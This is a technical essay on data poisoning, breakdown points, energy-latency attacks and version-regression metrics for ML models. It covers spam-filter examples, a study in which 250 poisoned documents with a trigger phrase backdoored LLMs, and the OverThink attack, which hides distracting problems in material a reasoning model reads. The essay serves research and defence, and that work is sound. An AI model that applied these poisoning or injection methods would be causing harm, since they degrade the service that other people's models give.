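With 25 added messages, the two averages are equal and the filter cannot tell the classes apart. With 26, the average for spam is below the average for legitimate mail, so the filter starts to reject low scores and deliver high ones.

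Accuracy gives little warning of the breakdown, falling by 9.7 percentage points over the first 24 messages and then by 47.7 over the next two. It falls slowly at first because the filter blocks more legitimate mail but also catches more spam, and the two effects partly cancel. The threshold is a better indicator. After ten messages it has moved almost halfway to −1, where the averages coincide, while accuracy has dropped by only 2.4 points. The gap between the two averages is better still, since it shrinks from 2 to 1.09, 0.33 and 0.06 before changing sign. AUC would not change until the averages swap order, because it does not depend on where the threshold is.

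The number 25 depends on how extreme the added messages can be. If their score is −*a*, the averages coincide after 200/(*a* − 1) messages. That is 100 messages at a score of −3 but only one at −201, which illustrates the mean's tiny breakdown point. No number of messages is enough if their score is −1 or above.

The breakdown also depends on the learning rule. A filter that sets its threshold midway between the class medians would have a threshold of −0.16 and an accuracy of 83.8% after 25 added messages. The spam and legitimate sides would swap only after about 95 added messages, when these make up nearly half of everything labelled spam. Lowering the added messages' score from −9 to −9,000 would not help the attacker.

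A filter that minimises mistakes on its training data fails in a third way, and its boundary gives no early warning. While the threshold is anywhere above −9, the filter gets every added message wrong, so those mistakes don't affect which threshold in that range is best. The threshold stays at 0, where the filter makes about 32 mistakes on the original messages and *m* on the added ones. Rejecting everything would mean 100 mistakes, which becomes the better choice at the 69th added message. The filter then suddenly goes from working normally to blocking all mail (or, with equally few mistakes, delivering all the original mail). Before that point, its boundary and clean accuracy don't change, but the share of mistakes on the training data rises from 16% to 37%, so this share is the better measure to monitor for such a filter.

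### What attackers have achieved

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes poisons the filter with messages full of ordinary words, which resembles adding messages at −9. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) measured the effect in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages and used a word list taken from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker must get the messages into the training set, but Barreno and colleagues consider this realistic in many cases because filters often train on all the mail they receive.

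Nelson and colleagues described the filter as unusable, though it was still better than random guessing. A filter that blocks 36% of legitimate mail and catches all spam is 82% accurate on an equal mixture. People stop using a spam filter long before it fails He's test, so a provider needs a stricter standard. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) suggests one based on the breakdown number, the smallest number of added examples that makes a method miss a promised level of performance. If the provider promised to block at most 25% of legitimate mail, the breakdown number of the filter with averages would be seven, or 3.4% of the training data, far fewer than the 25 messages that erase the difference between the classes. If the provider promised at most 10%, the breakdown number would be zero, because the filter fails that standard even without an attack.

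In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained classifiers on 100 images of two handwritten digits. They then copied a genuine image, gave it the wrong label, and repeatedly altered it in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of images. Adding this one image to the training data raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker needed to know the training data and the learning algorithm. The training set was also small, and a single example has more influence among 100 than it would among a million.

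A defender might try to remove outliers before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to get past such filters, including those that remove examples far from their neighbours or with unusually high training error. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each made the others look normal, and only in positions the defence would accept. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the defences failed.

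These errors are far above the minimum from Kearns and Li's formula, which is about 3% when 3% of the data is poisoned. That minimum applies to the best possible algorithm, and ordinary training methods can do much worse. The three experiments support the view that poisoning a small share of the data can make a classifier unacceptable. They are weaker evidence for the "utter breakdown" that Ramirez and colleagues describe, because none of them produced a classifier that was worse than guessing.

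### Which models and data resist

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) studied attacks in which the attacker first chooses harmful parameters, then looks for poisoned data that would make training produce them. They found that certain parameters cannot be reached unless the ratio of poisoned to clean data exceeds a threshold, which they could calculate in advance.

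The threshold exists because training settles where the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. At harmful parameters, the clean examples still pull towards better ones, so training settles there only if the poisoned examples cancel that pull. In logistic regression, a standard method for training linear classifiers, an example whose recorded label has score *t* pulls towards larger parameters with strength *t*/(1 + *eᵗ*), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. This strength is at most about 0.278. If the clean examples pull the other way with average strength *c*, the attacker needs at least about *c*/0.278 poisoned examples for every clean one.

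For the spam filter, the best parameters under logistic regression multiply each message's score by 2. Reversing the filter completely means multiplying by −2. Here *c* is exactly 2, so the attacker would need more than seven poisoned messages for every clean one. Multiplying by −0.02 instead produces the same wrong verdicts with much less confidence, and needs poisoned messages equal to only 3.7% of the clean data. The threshold for reaching one set of parameters can therefore be much higher than the amount of poisoning needed to cause the same errors. The poisoned messages for the −0.02 attack would have to score around −64 if labelled spam and +64 if labelled legitimate, so the provider can block it by rejecting such extreme messages before training.

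*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why linear classifiers on some datasets withstood the best known poisoning attacks without any defence. For normally distributed classes, the paper proves that a linear classifier can resist poisoning if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and poisoned examples can come only from a small region. The filter with averages behaves similarly. Moving the original class averages from ±1 to ±2 raises the number of added messages needed to make them coincide from 25 to about 57, and restricting added messages to scores of −3 or higher raises it from 25 to 100.

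Some algorithms also give suspicious examples less influence. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* compares methods that build a classifier in stages and reweight the examples at each stage. Suppose an example is labelled negative, but its features make that label only 0.1% likely. Compared with an example on the boundary, it gets about 32 times the weight under Real AdaBoost, an older method, and 0.008 times the weight under the newer ARB-2. An attacker who plants extreme examples would therefore have far more influence on Real AdaBoost than on ARB-2.

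Discarding suspicious training examples gives less protection when one class is small. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) studies a classifier that sets aside a fixed share of its training data as possible outliers. Its breakdown point can still be lower than that share, and outliers may replace most of one class's genuine examples. A provider with 100 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones should therefore measure the poisoned share of each class, because 100 added poisoned spam examples would be about 1% of the dataset but half of its spam.

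### Examining a boundary in many dimensions

The spam filter's boundary is a single number that anyone can read directly, but an image classifier's boundary is a surface in thousands of dimensions, so researchers have to examine it indirectly.

One approach is to measure the distance from particular inputs to the boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call this the input margin and define it as the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the model's decision. For a message that scores 0.8 in a filter with its threshold at 0, the margin is 0.8. The exact margin is intractable to compute for deep networks in general. Researchers can search for a nearby input that the model classifies differently, but a closer one may exist, so the distance they find is only an upper bound on the margin.

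The logit margin, which is the difference between the model's two highest class scores, is a substitute that takes less computation because it requires no search. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether it ranks images in the same order as the estimated input margin, using 32 classifiers of small photographs, all trained to withstand altered inputs. On a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86 for 30 classifiers, but 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. With the weakest classifier, a cut-off that caught 95% of the fragile images also flagged 83% of the sturdy ones, compared with 18% for one of the better classifiers. The logit margin is useful once someone has checked it against the input margin for the model being tested.

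Those experiments concerned altered inputs. Using margins to detect poisoning goes a step further and requires counting a margin as negative when the model's decision is wrong. Without the sign, the filter's margins would look almost the same just before and just after its sides swap, because the threshold moves only from −0.97 to −1.03. The signed margin of a legitimate message with a score of −1 falls from 1 before the attack to 0.03 after 24 added messages, which is a clear warning. The signs depend on correct labels, so this test needs a set of trusted examples.

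In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted two-dimensional slices of the decision boundary. Each slice was the plane through three images, made up of blends of the three, and they coloured each point by the class the network predicted. They compared two networks' boundaries numerically by counting the points where the predictions agreed across many such slices. The same procedure could compare a suspect model with one trained on trusted data. But the input space has thousands of dimensions, and most blends do not look like the inputs a model receives in use. A slice through three ordinary images would probably miss the region where a backdoor trigger changes the prediction.

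Checking whether retrained models agree is the most promising way to get a warning when the provider has no trusted data. The provider draws random samples from its training set, with replacement, trains a filter on each sample and checks how often the filters agree. With ten poisoned messages, the filter that uses averages would almost never be reversed. With 20, about 18% of the retrained filters would be reversed, and with 24, about 43% would be, while the original filter's accuracy would still be above 74%. The test would also give a warning for the filter that minimises mistakes as it approached its 69th poisoned message, because some samples would contain enough poisoned messages to make its decision boundary break down.

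However, retraining a large model dozens of times usually takes too much compute, and instability can have causes other than an attack, such as a small training set. An attack can also leave the boundary stable. If an attacker moves the boundary to a harmful position that the data strongly support, the retrained models will all give the same wrong answer.

### Share or number

Kearns and Li's limit and the breakdown point are both shares of the data, and a share is also the right unit for the filter that uses averages. If there were ten times as many original messages, the attacker would need ten times as many messages at −9 to make the averages coincide. On this view, large datasets offer some protection because corrupting 10% of them takes a lot of work.

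*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) suggests that this protection can fail for language models. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random words. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

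Attacks with 100 documents did not work reliably, but attacks with 250 did for every size of model, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Attackers and defenders who assumed that an attack needed a fixed percentage of the training text would have greatly overestimated the work involved.

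This attack was a backdoor, although the researchers' name for it, a denial-of-service attack, suggests a general collapse. The models continued to work normally on text without the trigger, so their decision boundary, to the extent that a language model has one, had not broken down for ordinary users. An attacker could still deny service selectively, for instance by placing the trigger in a web page that they did not want a model to summarise.

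The trigger probably also explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so close to 100% of the documents that teach the model what should follow it are poisoned, whatever the size of the dataset. A spam filter that learns a weight for each word would behave similarly if an attacker put an invented word only in poisoned messages. But to make the filter unreliable on ordinary mail, the attacker has to outweigh the clean messages that contain the same ordinary words, which grow in number with the dataset. The finding therefore gives no reason to think that 250 documents could make a large language model useless on every prompt.

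## Whether a slow model and a wrong model are both unavailable

A spam filter that can no longer separate spam from legitimate mail can still return a verdict on every message within milliseconds. The filter is available on a narrow view of availability, which requires only timely answers, but not on a broad view, which also requires the answers to be useful.

### The case for each view

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) define availability broadly in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI applications, led by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They require an available application to run on time and "as intended". Their example is a chatbot that keeps learning from its users and starts to give mostly offensive replies when they flood it with expletives. They count this as reduced availability, even if the chatbot still replies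 promptly and shows no sign of an error, because it no longer works in its original form and quality. They cite a 2016 news report about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to be racist.

The remedy is a good argument for their view. Under the catalogue, operators of such models should be able to return to the last version at any time. Restoring the previous day's version of a chatbot is much like restoring a server after a disk failure, and in both cases users had no usable service until then.

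But "original form and quality" does not set a threshold. A chatbot that has picked up two swear words has also changed, while one that was offensive from its first day would still meet the standard. The catalogue's minimum list of criteria for damage includes the length of the downtime, the number of people and systems affected, the cost and the longest permissible delay, but not the quality of the replies. An assessor would have to decide how bad the chatbot's replies must be to count as downtime before measuring how long the downtime lasted.

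The narrow view avoids this problem, because an operator can time an answer without knowing whether it is right. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the usual definition of availability as timely and reliable access, and present their slowdown attack as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning part of a system. But they concede that poisoning that lowers accuracy "may be seen in some contexts as reducing availability".

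Papernot and colleagues describe attacks on integrity and availability as "closely related in goal and method". They count attacks that reduce a model's quality, speed or accessibility as attacks on availability, and separate the two properties by the attacker's aim. An integrity attack produces outputs the attacker has chosen, while an availability attack stops people from getting meaningful outputs. This distinction is hard to apply to a single mistake. If a self-driving car misreads a sign and speeds up, the attacker may have wanted it to speed up, or may only have wanted it to behave erratically.

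A wrong model can also make a larger system unavailable. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a network controller that relies on a model to detect intrusions. If nobody can guarantee the model's integrity, the whole network may become unavailable.

A slow model can likewise make a larger system wrong. Suppose a mail server waits one second for the spam filter and delivers any message that has no verdict by then. If the filter is late for a fifth of all mail, the share of spam that reaches inboxes rises from 15.9% to 32.7%, although the filter is no less accurate. If the server rejects unchecked messages instead, it blocks 32.7% of legitimate mail. Under the error account, the server's rule for late verdicts therefore determines whether the slowdown counts as an attack on integrity or on availability.

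### Measures of service

Uptime is the share of time during which a service responds. An uptime of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime a year.

Response time, or latency, is the delay between a request and its answer. Operators usually describe typical response time by the median and the worst case by the maximum or a high percentile. If 99 requests take 10 milliseconds each and one takes six seconds, the median is 10 milliseconds, the mean is about 70 milliseconds and the maximum is six seconds. The 99th percentile is also 10 milliseconds, so even a high percentile can leave out the slowest request.

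Throughput is the number of requests the service completes per second. Resource use per request can be measured in energy or, for a language model, in output tokens, including any reasoning the model generates before its final answer.

Cost matters for availability because capacity is limited. Suppose the spam filter handles one message at a time and needs 10 milliseconds for each, so it can process 100 a second. If 50 ordinary messages arrive every second, it is busy half the time. An attacker then adds two messages a second that take 300 milliseconds each. The work arriving every second is now

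50 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 seconds.

The backlog grows by a tenth of a second every second, so after an hour a new message waits six minutes. The filter's threshold is still 0, so its verdicts on ordinary mail are still 84.1% accurate when they arrive. Limiting requests to 100 a second would not help, because only 52 are arriving.

If a share *s* of requests each need *k* times as much computation as the rest, the average computation per request rises by a factor of 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). When *k* is 30, as in this example, capacity halves when *s* reaches about 3.4%.

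Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs need before the model is deployed, then stopping any request that exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the attacker's two messages would together take only a tenth of a second, and the backlog would never form. But the filter would also stop any legitimate message that needed longer.

A self-driving car needs to do more than return an error. Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing such systems for the worst case, with a fallback if necessary, and mention draft safety standards under which a confused car slows to a stop in its lane. Stopping may prevent a crash, but Papernot and colleagues count an attack that stops a car and blocks a highway as a possible denial of service.

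### Inputs that cost more to process

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "sponge examples" for inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Text models are vulnerable because their workload depends on the number of tokens they read and write. In one of the paper's examples, the word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but one typo raises the count to seven.

In four tests on translation models, with inputs of only 15 characters, sponge examples multiplied energy use on a graphics processor by 4 to 31 and processing time by 4 to 26. When a model only had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, energy use at most roughly doubled, and time rose by no more than 27%. For image classifiers, which usually process inputs of a fixed size, simulated energy use rose by 1–3%.

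These were white-box attacks. When the researchers reused sponge examples from one translation model on three others, without querying them first, GPU processing time rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3. They also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service by trying inputs and timing the replies. With 50-character inputs, the response time rose from one millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some translations were thousands of characters long. The researchers could not see inside the service to check whether the delay was all computing time. If it was, one such request in 6,000 would halve the capacity of a service that handled requests one by one.

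Sponge examples do not change the model, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same. It is less clear whether its answers to the sponge examples are correct. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on attacks against spiking neural networks, describes the original sponge examples as preserving the model's predicted class. But Shumailov and colleagues' main results concern energy and time, and a meaningless string has no correct translation to check the output against. Azure's translator gave its translations of the sponge examples confidence scores above 0.9, so monitoring for low confidence would not have revealed the attack.

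The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) reports that finding inputs that slow a model down can take prohibitively long for an attacker who can only query the model, partly because the model takes longer to answer as the inputs improve.

### Models trained to use more energy

An attacker who can interfere with training does not need special inputs to raise a model's energy use. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) studied a victim who pays an outside company to train an image classifier and checks only its accuracy. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The attack changes some of the training updates so that fewer of the network's internal values are zero and the chip can skip fewer multiplications.

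The table gives results for the stronger version of the attack when it altered 15% of the updates. Besides CIFAR-10, the researchers used GTSRB, which contains traffic signs, and CelebA, which contains faces.

| Data and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Energy use after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 1.30 |
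| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 1.26 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 1.35 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 1.46 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 1.57 |

Accuracy fell slightly in four cases and rose in two, so the victim's check would probably not have caught the attack. However, the energy figures come from a simulated chip, and the main experiments did not measure response time. The damage is also limited, because the attack can only cancel the savings from skipping zeros. The clean VGG16 network on CelebA used 62.7% of the energy it would have needed without skipping, so the attack could multiply its energy use by at most 1.59, and it came very close to that limit.

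An energy limit would be hard to set in advance because normal energy use depends on the data and the architecture. Before any attack, the six networks used between 63% and 77% of the energy they would have needed without skipping. Cinà and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knew the limit could stay just below it.

They first tried a different training objective, which made the network's internal values larger instead of making fewer of them zero. On CelebA, with 15% of the updates altered, it reduced VGG16's accuracy from 77.1% to 26.9% and its energy use by 23%. Someone who monitored only energy use would have concluded that the model had improved.

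### Reasoning models that think for too long

A reasoning model generates intermediate text, often at length, before it gives its final answer. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack on applications in which such a model reads material from untrusted sources. The attacker hides a distracting problem in that material, and the model spends tokens on it before answering the user's question. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were:

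- 46-fold on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages
- 27-fold on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes current events
- 12.7-fold for coding agents
- 12-fold on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems
- 2.7-fold in early tests that included images

These are maximum increases in tokens, not average delays. Response time depends on how fast the service generates tokens and how busy it is, but the effect on capacity is easier to calculate. If a service can generate a million tokens a minute and a normal request takes 1,000, it can answer 1,000 requests a minute. If each request took 46,000 tokens, it could answer only 21 a minute.

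The paper says the hidden problems preserve the expected answers, which makes the attack difficult for users to notice. A test that checks only final answers could miss it for the same reason. Prompt-injection guardrails, filtering and paraphrasing were largely ineffective. Limiting each user's requests would also be a poor defence, because the resource-intensive requests come from ordinary users who don't know that the material contains the hidden problems.

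### What a specification would have to state

Each measure leaves some failures undetected:

| Measure | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|
| Uptime | Slow answers and wrong answers |
| Median response time | Long delays for a minority of users, and wrong answers |
| Worst-case response time | Prompt wrong answers, and extra energy use that causes no delay |
| Throughput | Wrong answers, and rising costs while there is spare capacity |
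| Energy or tokens per request | Wrong answers, and outages during which the service handles no requests |
| Clean accuracy | Outages, delays and rising costs |

An operator should report speed and correctness separately, even if a contract counts both slow and wrong answers as unavailability. A combined measure, the share of requests that receive a correct answer in time, can give the same score to models with different problems. A filter that is 84.1% accurate and late for half its messages would score 42%, and so would a filter that is never late but only 42% accurate. The first filter needs more capacity or a limit on requests that need a lot of computation, while the second needs retraining.

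For the spam filter, such a contract might require a verdict within one second on 99.9% of messages in every hour. It might also require the filter to miss at most 20% of spam and reject at most 20% of legitimate mail in a labelled monthly sample. The attacker's two slow-to-process messages a second would breach the first requirement, and swapping most of the training labels would breach the second. The contract would also have to state whether an attacker's own messages count towards the 99.9%, what the mail server does when a verdict is late, and whether a breach of the accuracy requirement counts as downtime.

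A contract for the chatbot would be harder to write, because most messages have many acceptable replies. The contract could cap the share of replies in a regular sample that reviewers judge offensive, and count the chatbot as unavailable from when it exceeds that cap until the operator restores an acceptable version.

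## Distance from an earlier model version as a measure of robustness

Ramirez and colleagues propose measuring a model's robustness by its distance from its "last best version", much as an operator who restores the last acceptable version of a chatbot uses that version as a standard. They give no formula for the distance and do not explain in what respect the earlier version should be best.

If robustness means that a model keeps working properly despite bad training data, a robust model should be close to the model that good data would have produced. Comparing two versions can also reveal a problem early, and some comparisons don't require knowing the right answers. But a short distance is evidence of robustness only if the distance measures something relevant and the earlier version, called the reference version here, is a good standard.

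### Five candidate distances

At least five measures fit the description:

- Parameter distance is the straight-line distance between the two versions' parameters, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.
- Accuracy difference is the new version's accuracy minus the reference version's, on the same test set.
- Disagreement is the share of inputs to which the two versions give different answers. It requires no labels.
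- Output divergence compares the probabilities that the versions give to each class. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the reference version's probability for a class, *q* is the new version's, and the sum covers all classes.
- The negative flip rate is the share of test inputs that the reference version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse.

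The accuracy difference equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. With two classes, disagreement is the sum of the two rates. With more classes, it also includes inputs for which both versions predict different wrong classes.

Output divergence reflects changes in confidence even when every verdict stays the same. If the probability that a message is spam falls from 99% to 60%, the divergence is 0.46, although the filter rejects the message either way. If the probability falls from 51% to 49%, the filter delivers a message that it used to reject, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

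### Parameters can move without changing the model

Suppose a network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, computes *b* × max(0, *ax*). Changing (*a*, *b*) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) moves the parameters by √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.0, but changes no output, because the factors of 10 and 0.1 cancel. Changing them from (1, 1) to (1, −1) moves them by only 2 but reverses the sign of every nonzero output.

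Large networks allow many more harmless changes. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters without changing any output.

Even if ordinary training doesn't make such odd moves, how small a step must be to have a small effect depends on the starting point. Lowering *b* by 0.1 reduces the network's outputs by 10% at (1, 1), but makes every output zero at (10, 0.1), where the network behaves identically before the change. Parameter distance is also undefined if the new version has a different architecture, which is a common reason for an update.

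### What a rise in accuracy can hide

If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, the new version might get another 1% of inputs right and make no new mistakes. It might also correct 5% that the reference version got wrong and fail on 4% that the reference version got right, which is a negative flip rate of 4%. The rate could be as high as 9%, if the reference version was right on every input that the new version gets wrong.

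Users notice these losses. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compares them to regressions in ordinary software, where an update breaks something that used to work. In malware detection, a negative flip either blocks a legitimate program that used to run or lets through malware that the old version caught.

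The measures can rank updates to the spam filter in different orders. Suppose the provider adds a second score, independent of the first and equally informative, and rejects a message if their sum is above 0. The table compares this improvement with three label-flipping attacks from earlier examples. The reference version is the original filter, which is 84.1% accurate.

| New version | Threshold moves by | Accuracy | Disagreement | Negative flips | Positive flips |
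|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score added | Not comparable | 92.1% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| 200 random spam labels flipped | 0.26 | 83.4% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 200 chosen spam labels flipped | 1.55 | 64.3% | 35.2% | 27.5% | 7.7% |
| Most labels swapped in both classes | 0 | 15.9% | 100% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Measured by disagreement, the improved filter is more than twice as far from the original as the filter with 200 random flips, which is slightly worse than the original. Their negative flip rates rank the two filters correctly but are close together, so the provider would need the positive flips as well. Breaking the flips down by class would also help. With 200 random flips, every negative flip is a spam message that the original filter caught. The most damaging attack does not move the threshold.

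### Training for fewer negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, set out to reduce negative flips during training. They add a penalty to the usual training loss, so that the new version pays a price for departing from the reference version. In one form of the method, the penalty for an input *x* is

(α + β·*c*) × ½‖*f*(*x*) − *f*ᵣ(*x*)‖².

Here *f*(*x*) and *f*ᵣ(*x*) are the logits of the new and reference versions, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The value of *c* is 1 if the reference version classified the input correctly and 0 otherwise. With α at 1 and β at 2, a given difference in logits is weighted three times as heavily when the reference version was right as when it was wrong.

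Many models have about the same error rate but make different mistakes. The penalty steers training towards models that keep the reference version's correct answers. Developers usually inherit the reference version and can adjust only the new one. However, Yan and colleagues note that developers who can still design the reference version could make it easier to update.

### More robust models with new weaknesses

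Angioni and colleagues asked whether updates also reduce robustness to adversarial examples. They define a robustness negative flip as an input on which an attack fails against the old version but succeeds against the new one. The tester must search for an adversarial example against each version separately, because an alteration that fools one may not fool the other. Their searches could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range in CIFAR-10 images and 4/255 in ImageNet images.

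The CIFAR-10 comparison covered seven published classifiers, all built to resist adversarial examples. Their robust error, the share of 2,000 test images they misclassified under attack, ranged from 36.7% to 44.2%. Each of the 21 possible replacements of one classifier with a more robust one caused robustness negative flips, on between 2.5% and 6.3% of the images.

In the update where the most images lost robustness, robust error still fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points combined a loss of robustness on 6.3% of images with a gain on about 7.2%. Ordinary error could also hide losses. One model replacement lowered it from 12.97% to 12.89%, but the new model misclassified 4.09% of images that the old one had classified correctly (negative flips).

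Angioni and colleagues found that ordinary and robustness negative flips affected almost entirely different images. No more than about 0.03% of images on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet withstood the attack before an update and were then misclassified afterwards even without an attack. A developer who counts negative flips only on unattacked images would therefore miss nearly all the images that had lost their robustness.

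These counts depend on the quality of the attack, since a better search might show that an image was vulnerable before the update.

### A training constraint that covers attacks

Angioni and colleagues then tried to prevent both kinds of flip with robustness-congruent adversarial training. It works on three models: the old version, a more robust new version that someone has already trained, and the model in training, which starts as a copy of the new version. The procedure repeats these steps:

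1. For each training image, look for the permitted alteration *x*′ that gives the model in training the highest loss.
2. Calculate γ*L* + α*D*ₙ + β*cD*ₒ for the altered image.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce this total.

*L* is the ordinary loss for a wrong answer. *D*ₙ and *D*ₒ are half the squared distances between the model's logits and those of the new and old versions. *c* is 1 if the old version classifies the altered image correctly, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The model therefore stays close to the new version on every image, but to the old version only on those the old version classifies correctly after alteration.

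They compared this method with three others. Simple replacement installs the new version as it is. Positive-congruent training fine-tunes the new version on ordinary images with the penalty described above, and an adversarial variant does the same on altered images. One CIFAR-10 update gave these results:

| Method | Error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
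| Old version, not updated | 15.48% | – | 44.05% | – |
| Simple replacement | 12.89% | 3.27% | 40.65% | 5.25% |
| Positive-congruent | 5.35% | 1.12% | 84.05% | 40.35% |
| Positive-congruent, adversarial variant | 8.81% | 1.65% | 47.00% | 8.35% |
| Robustness-congruent | 11.81% | 2.27% | 40.45% | 4.85% |

Of the four updated models, the one produced by positive-congruent training was closest to the old version, as measured by negative flips on unaltered images, but it was by far the least robust. Ranked from closest to farthest, the four models are almost in order from least to most robust. This is strong evidence against using negative flips on ordinary inputs to measure robustness to altered ones. It is only a minor criticism of Yan and colleagues, who designed their method to preserve accuracy.

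The next table gives average changes relative to simple replacement, in percentage points, for ten updates on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method and dataset | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent, CIFAR-10 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Adversarial variant, CIFAR-10 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |
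| Positive-congruent, ImageNet | −0.30 | +22.50 | +14.85 |
| Adversarial variant, ImageNet | +0.17 | −0.62 | +0.03 |
| Robustness-congruent, ImageNet | −0.55 | −1.61 | −0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, robustness-congruent training had the lowest combined total of ordinary negative flips and robustness negative flips in eight of the ten updates. Its clearest benefit was reducing ordinary negative flips with almost no loss of robustness. The evidence that it also reduced robustness negative flips is weak, since the average improvement was 0.18 points and the standard deviation for a single measurement was about 0.5. Angioni and colleagues chose the ten updates because they had the highest rates of robustness negative flips, so a typical update might have fewer of these flips to remove.

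Angioni and colleagues also prove that a model constrained against negative flips can still learn well. As the number of training examples grows, the model's error approaches the lowest that the constraint allows. The gap shrinks at the usual rate, so quadrupling the examples roughly halves it. The proof assumes that all examples come from one unchanging distribution, so they leave spam and malware, which change quickly, to future work.

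### A trusted dataset as the reference

A spam filter that nobody updates stays at distance zero from its reference version, even if spammers change their wording and its accuracy falls sharply. *Estimating Degradation of Machine Learning Data Assets* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) describes two usual ways to detect such a decline. An operator can compare predictions with outcomes, but the outcomes may not be known until later, as with a forecast of a month's total rainfall. The operator can also check whether the inputs still resemble the training data, which requires no outcomes but gives only indirect evidence about performance.

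Mauri and Damiani propose keeping a "gold standard" dataset to test a model after its training data changes. People could pick the examples by hand, either from trusted sources or from data collected before anyone could have tampered with it. Because this takes too long for large datasets, they also describe an automatic method. It takes a group of related data points, such as the same small patch from four images, and for each pixel chooses the value on which the four agree most.

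To measure the change, they draw the smallest convex shape around all the gold-standard points that a model assigns to a class, then do the same for the changed model. If *U* is the area that the two shapes cover together and *I* is the area of their overlap, the severity of the change is

*S* = *U*/(*U* + *I*).

Identical shapes give 1/2, and shapes that do not overlap give 1.

Mauri and Damiani tested the index on a network that sorted Belgian traffic signs into five groups. After they added random noise images equal to 10% or 20% of the training set, *S* stayed between 0.500 and 0.503 for every group, and the network was 97.2% accurate in both cases. Over four runs, changes in the index had a correlation of 0.75 with changes in accuracy, which they take as a sign that the index predicts accuracy well. Four runs are too few to support this, because two unrelated quantities would show a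 correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

Another weakness of the index is that a point well inside the shape can change class without affecting *S*, while a single remote point can change *S* a lot. The traffic-sign results included both cases.

The automatic method has a more serious security problem, because it builds the gold standard from the suspect training data. An attacker who controls three of the four patches in a group can largely determine the resulting "golden" point. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* later presented the approach as a way to assess degradation in production, where the hand-picked version would be much safer. A hand-picked dataset also gives the operator a standard that doesn't depend on any earlier model being good.

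### Language models and random variation

Randomness in language models' answers complicates comparisons between versions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question in a test correctly. If a tester asks every question twice, the model will be right the first time and wrong the second on about 16% of them. A provider that compared one answer per question from each of two versions could therefore find a negative flip rate of about 16% even if the versions were identical.

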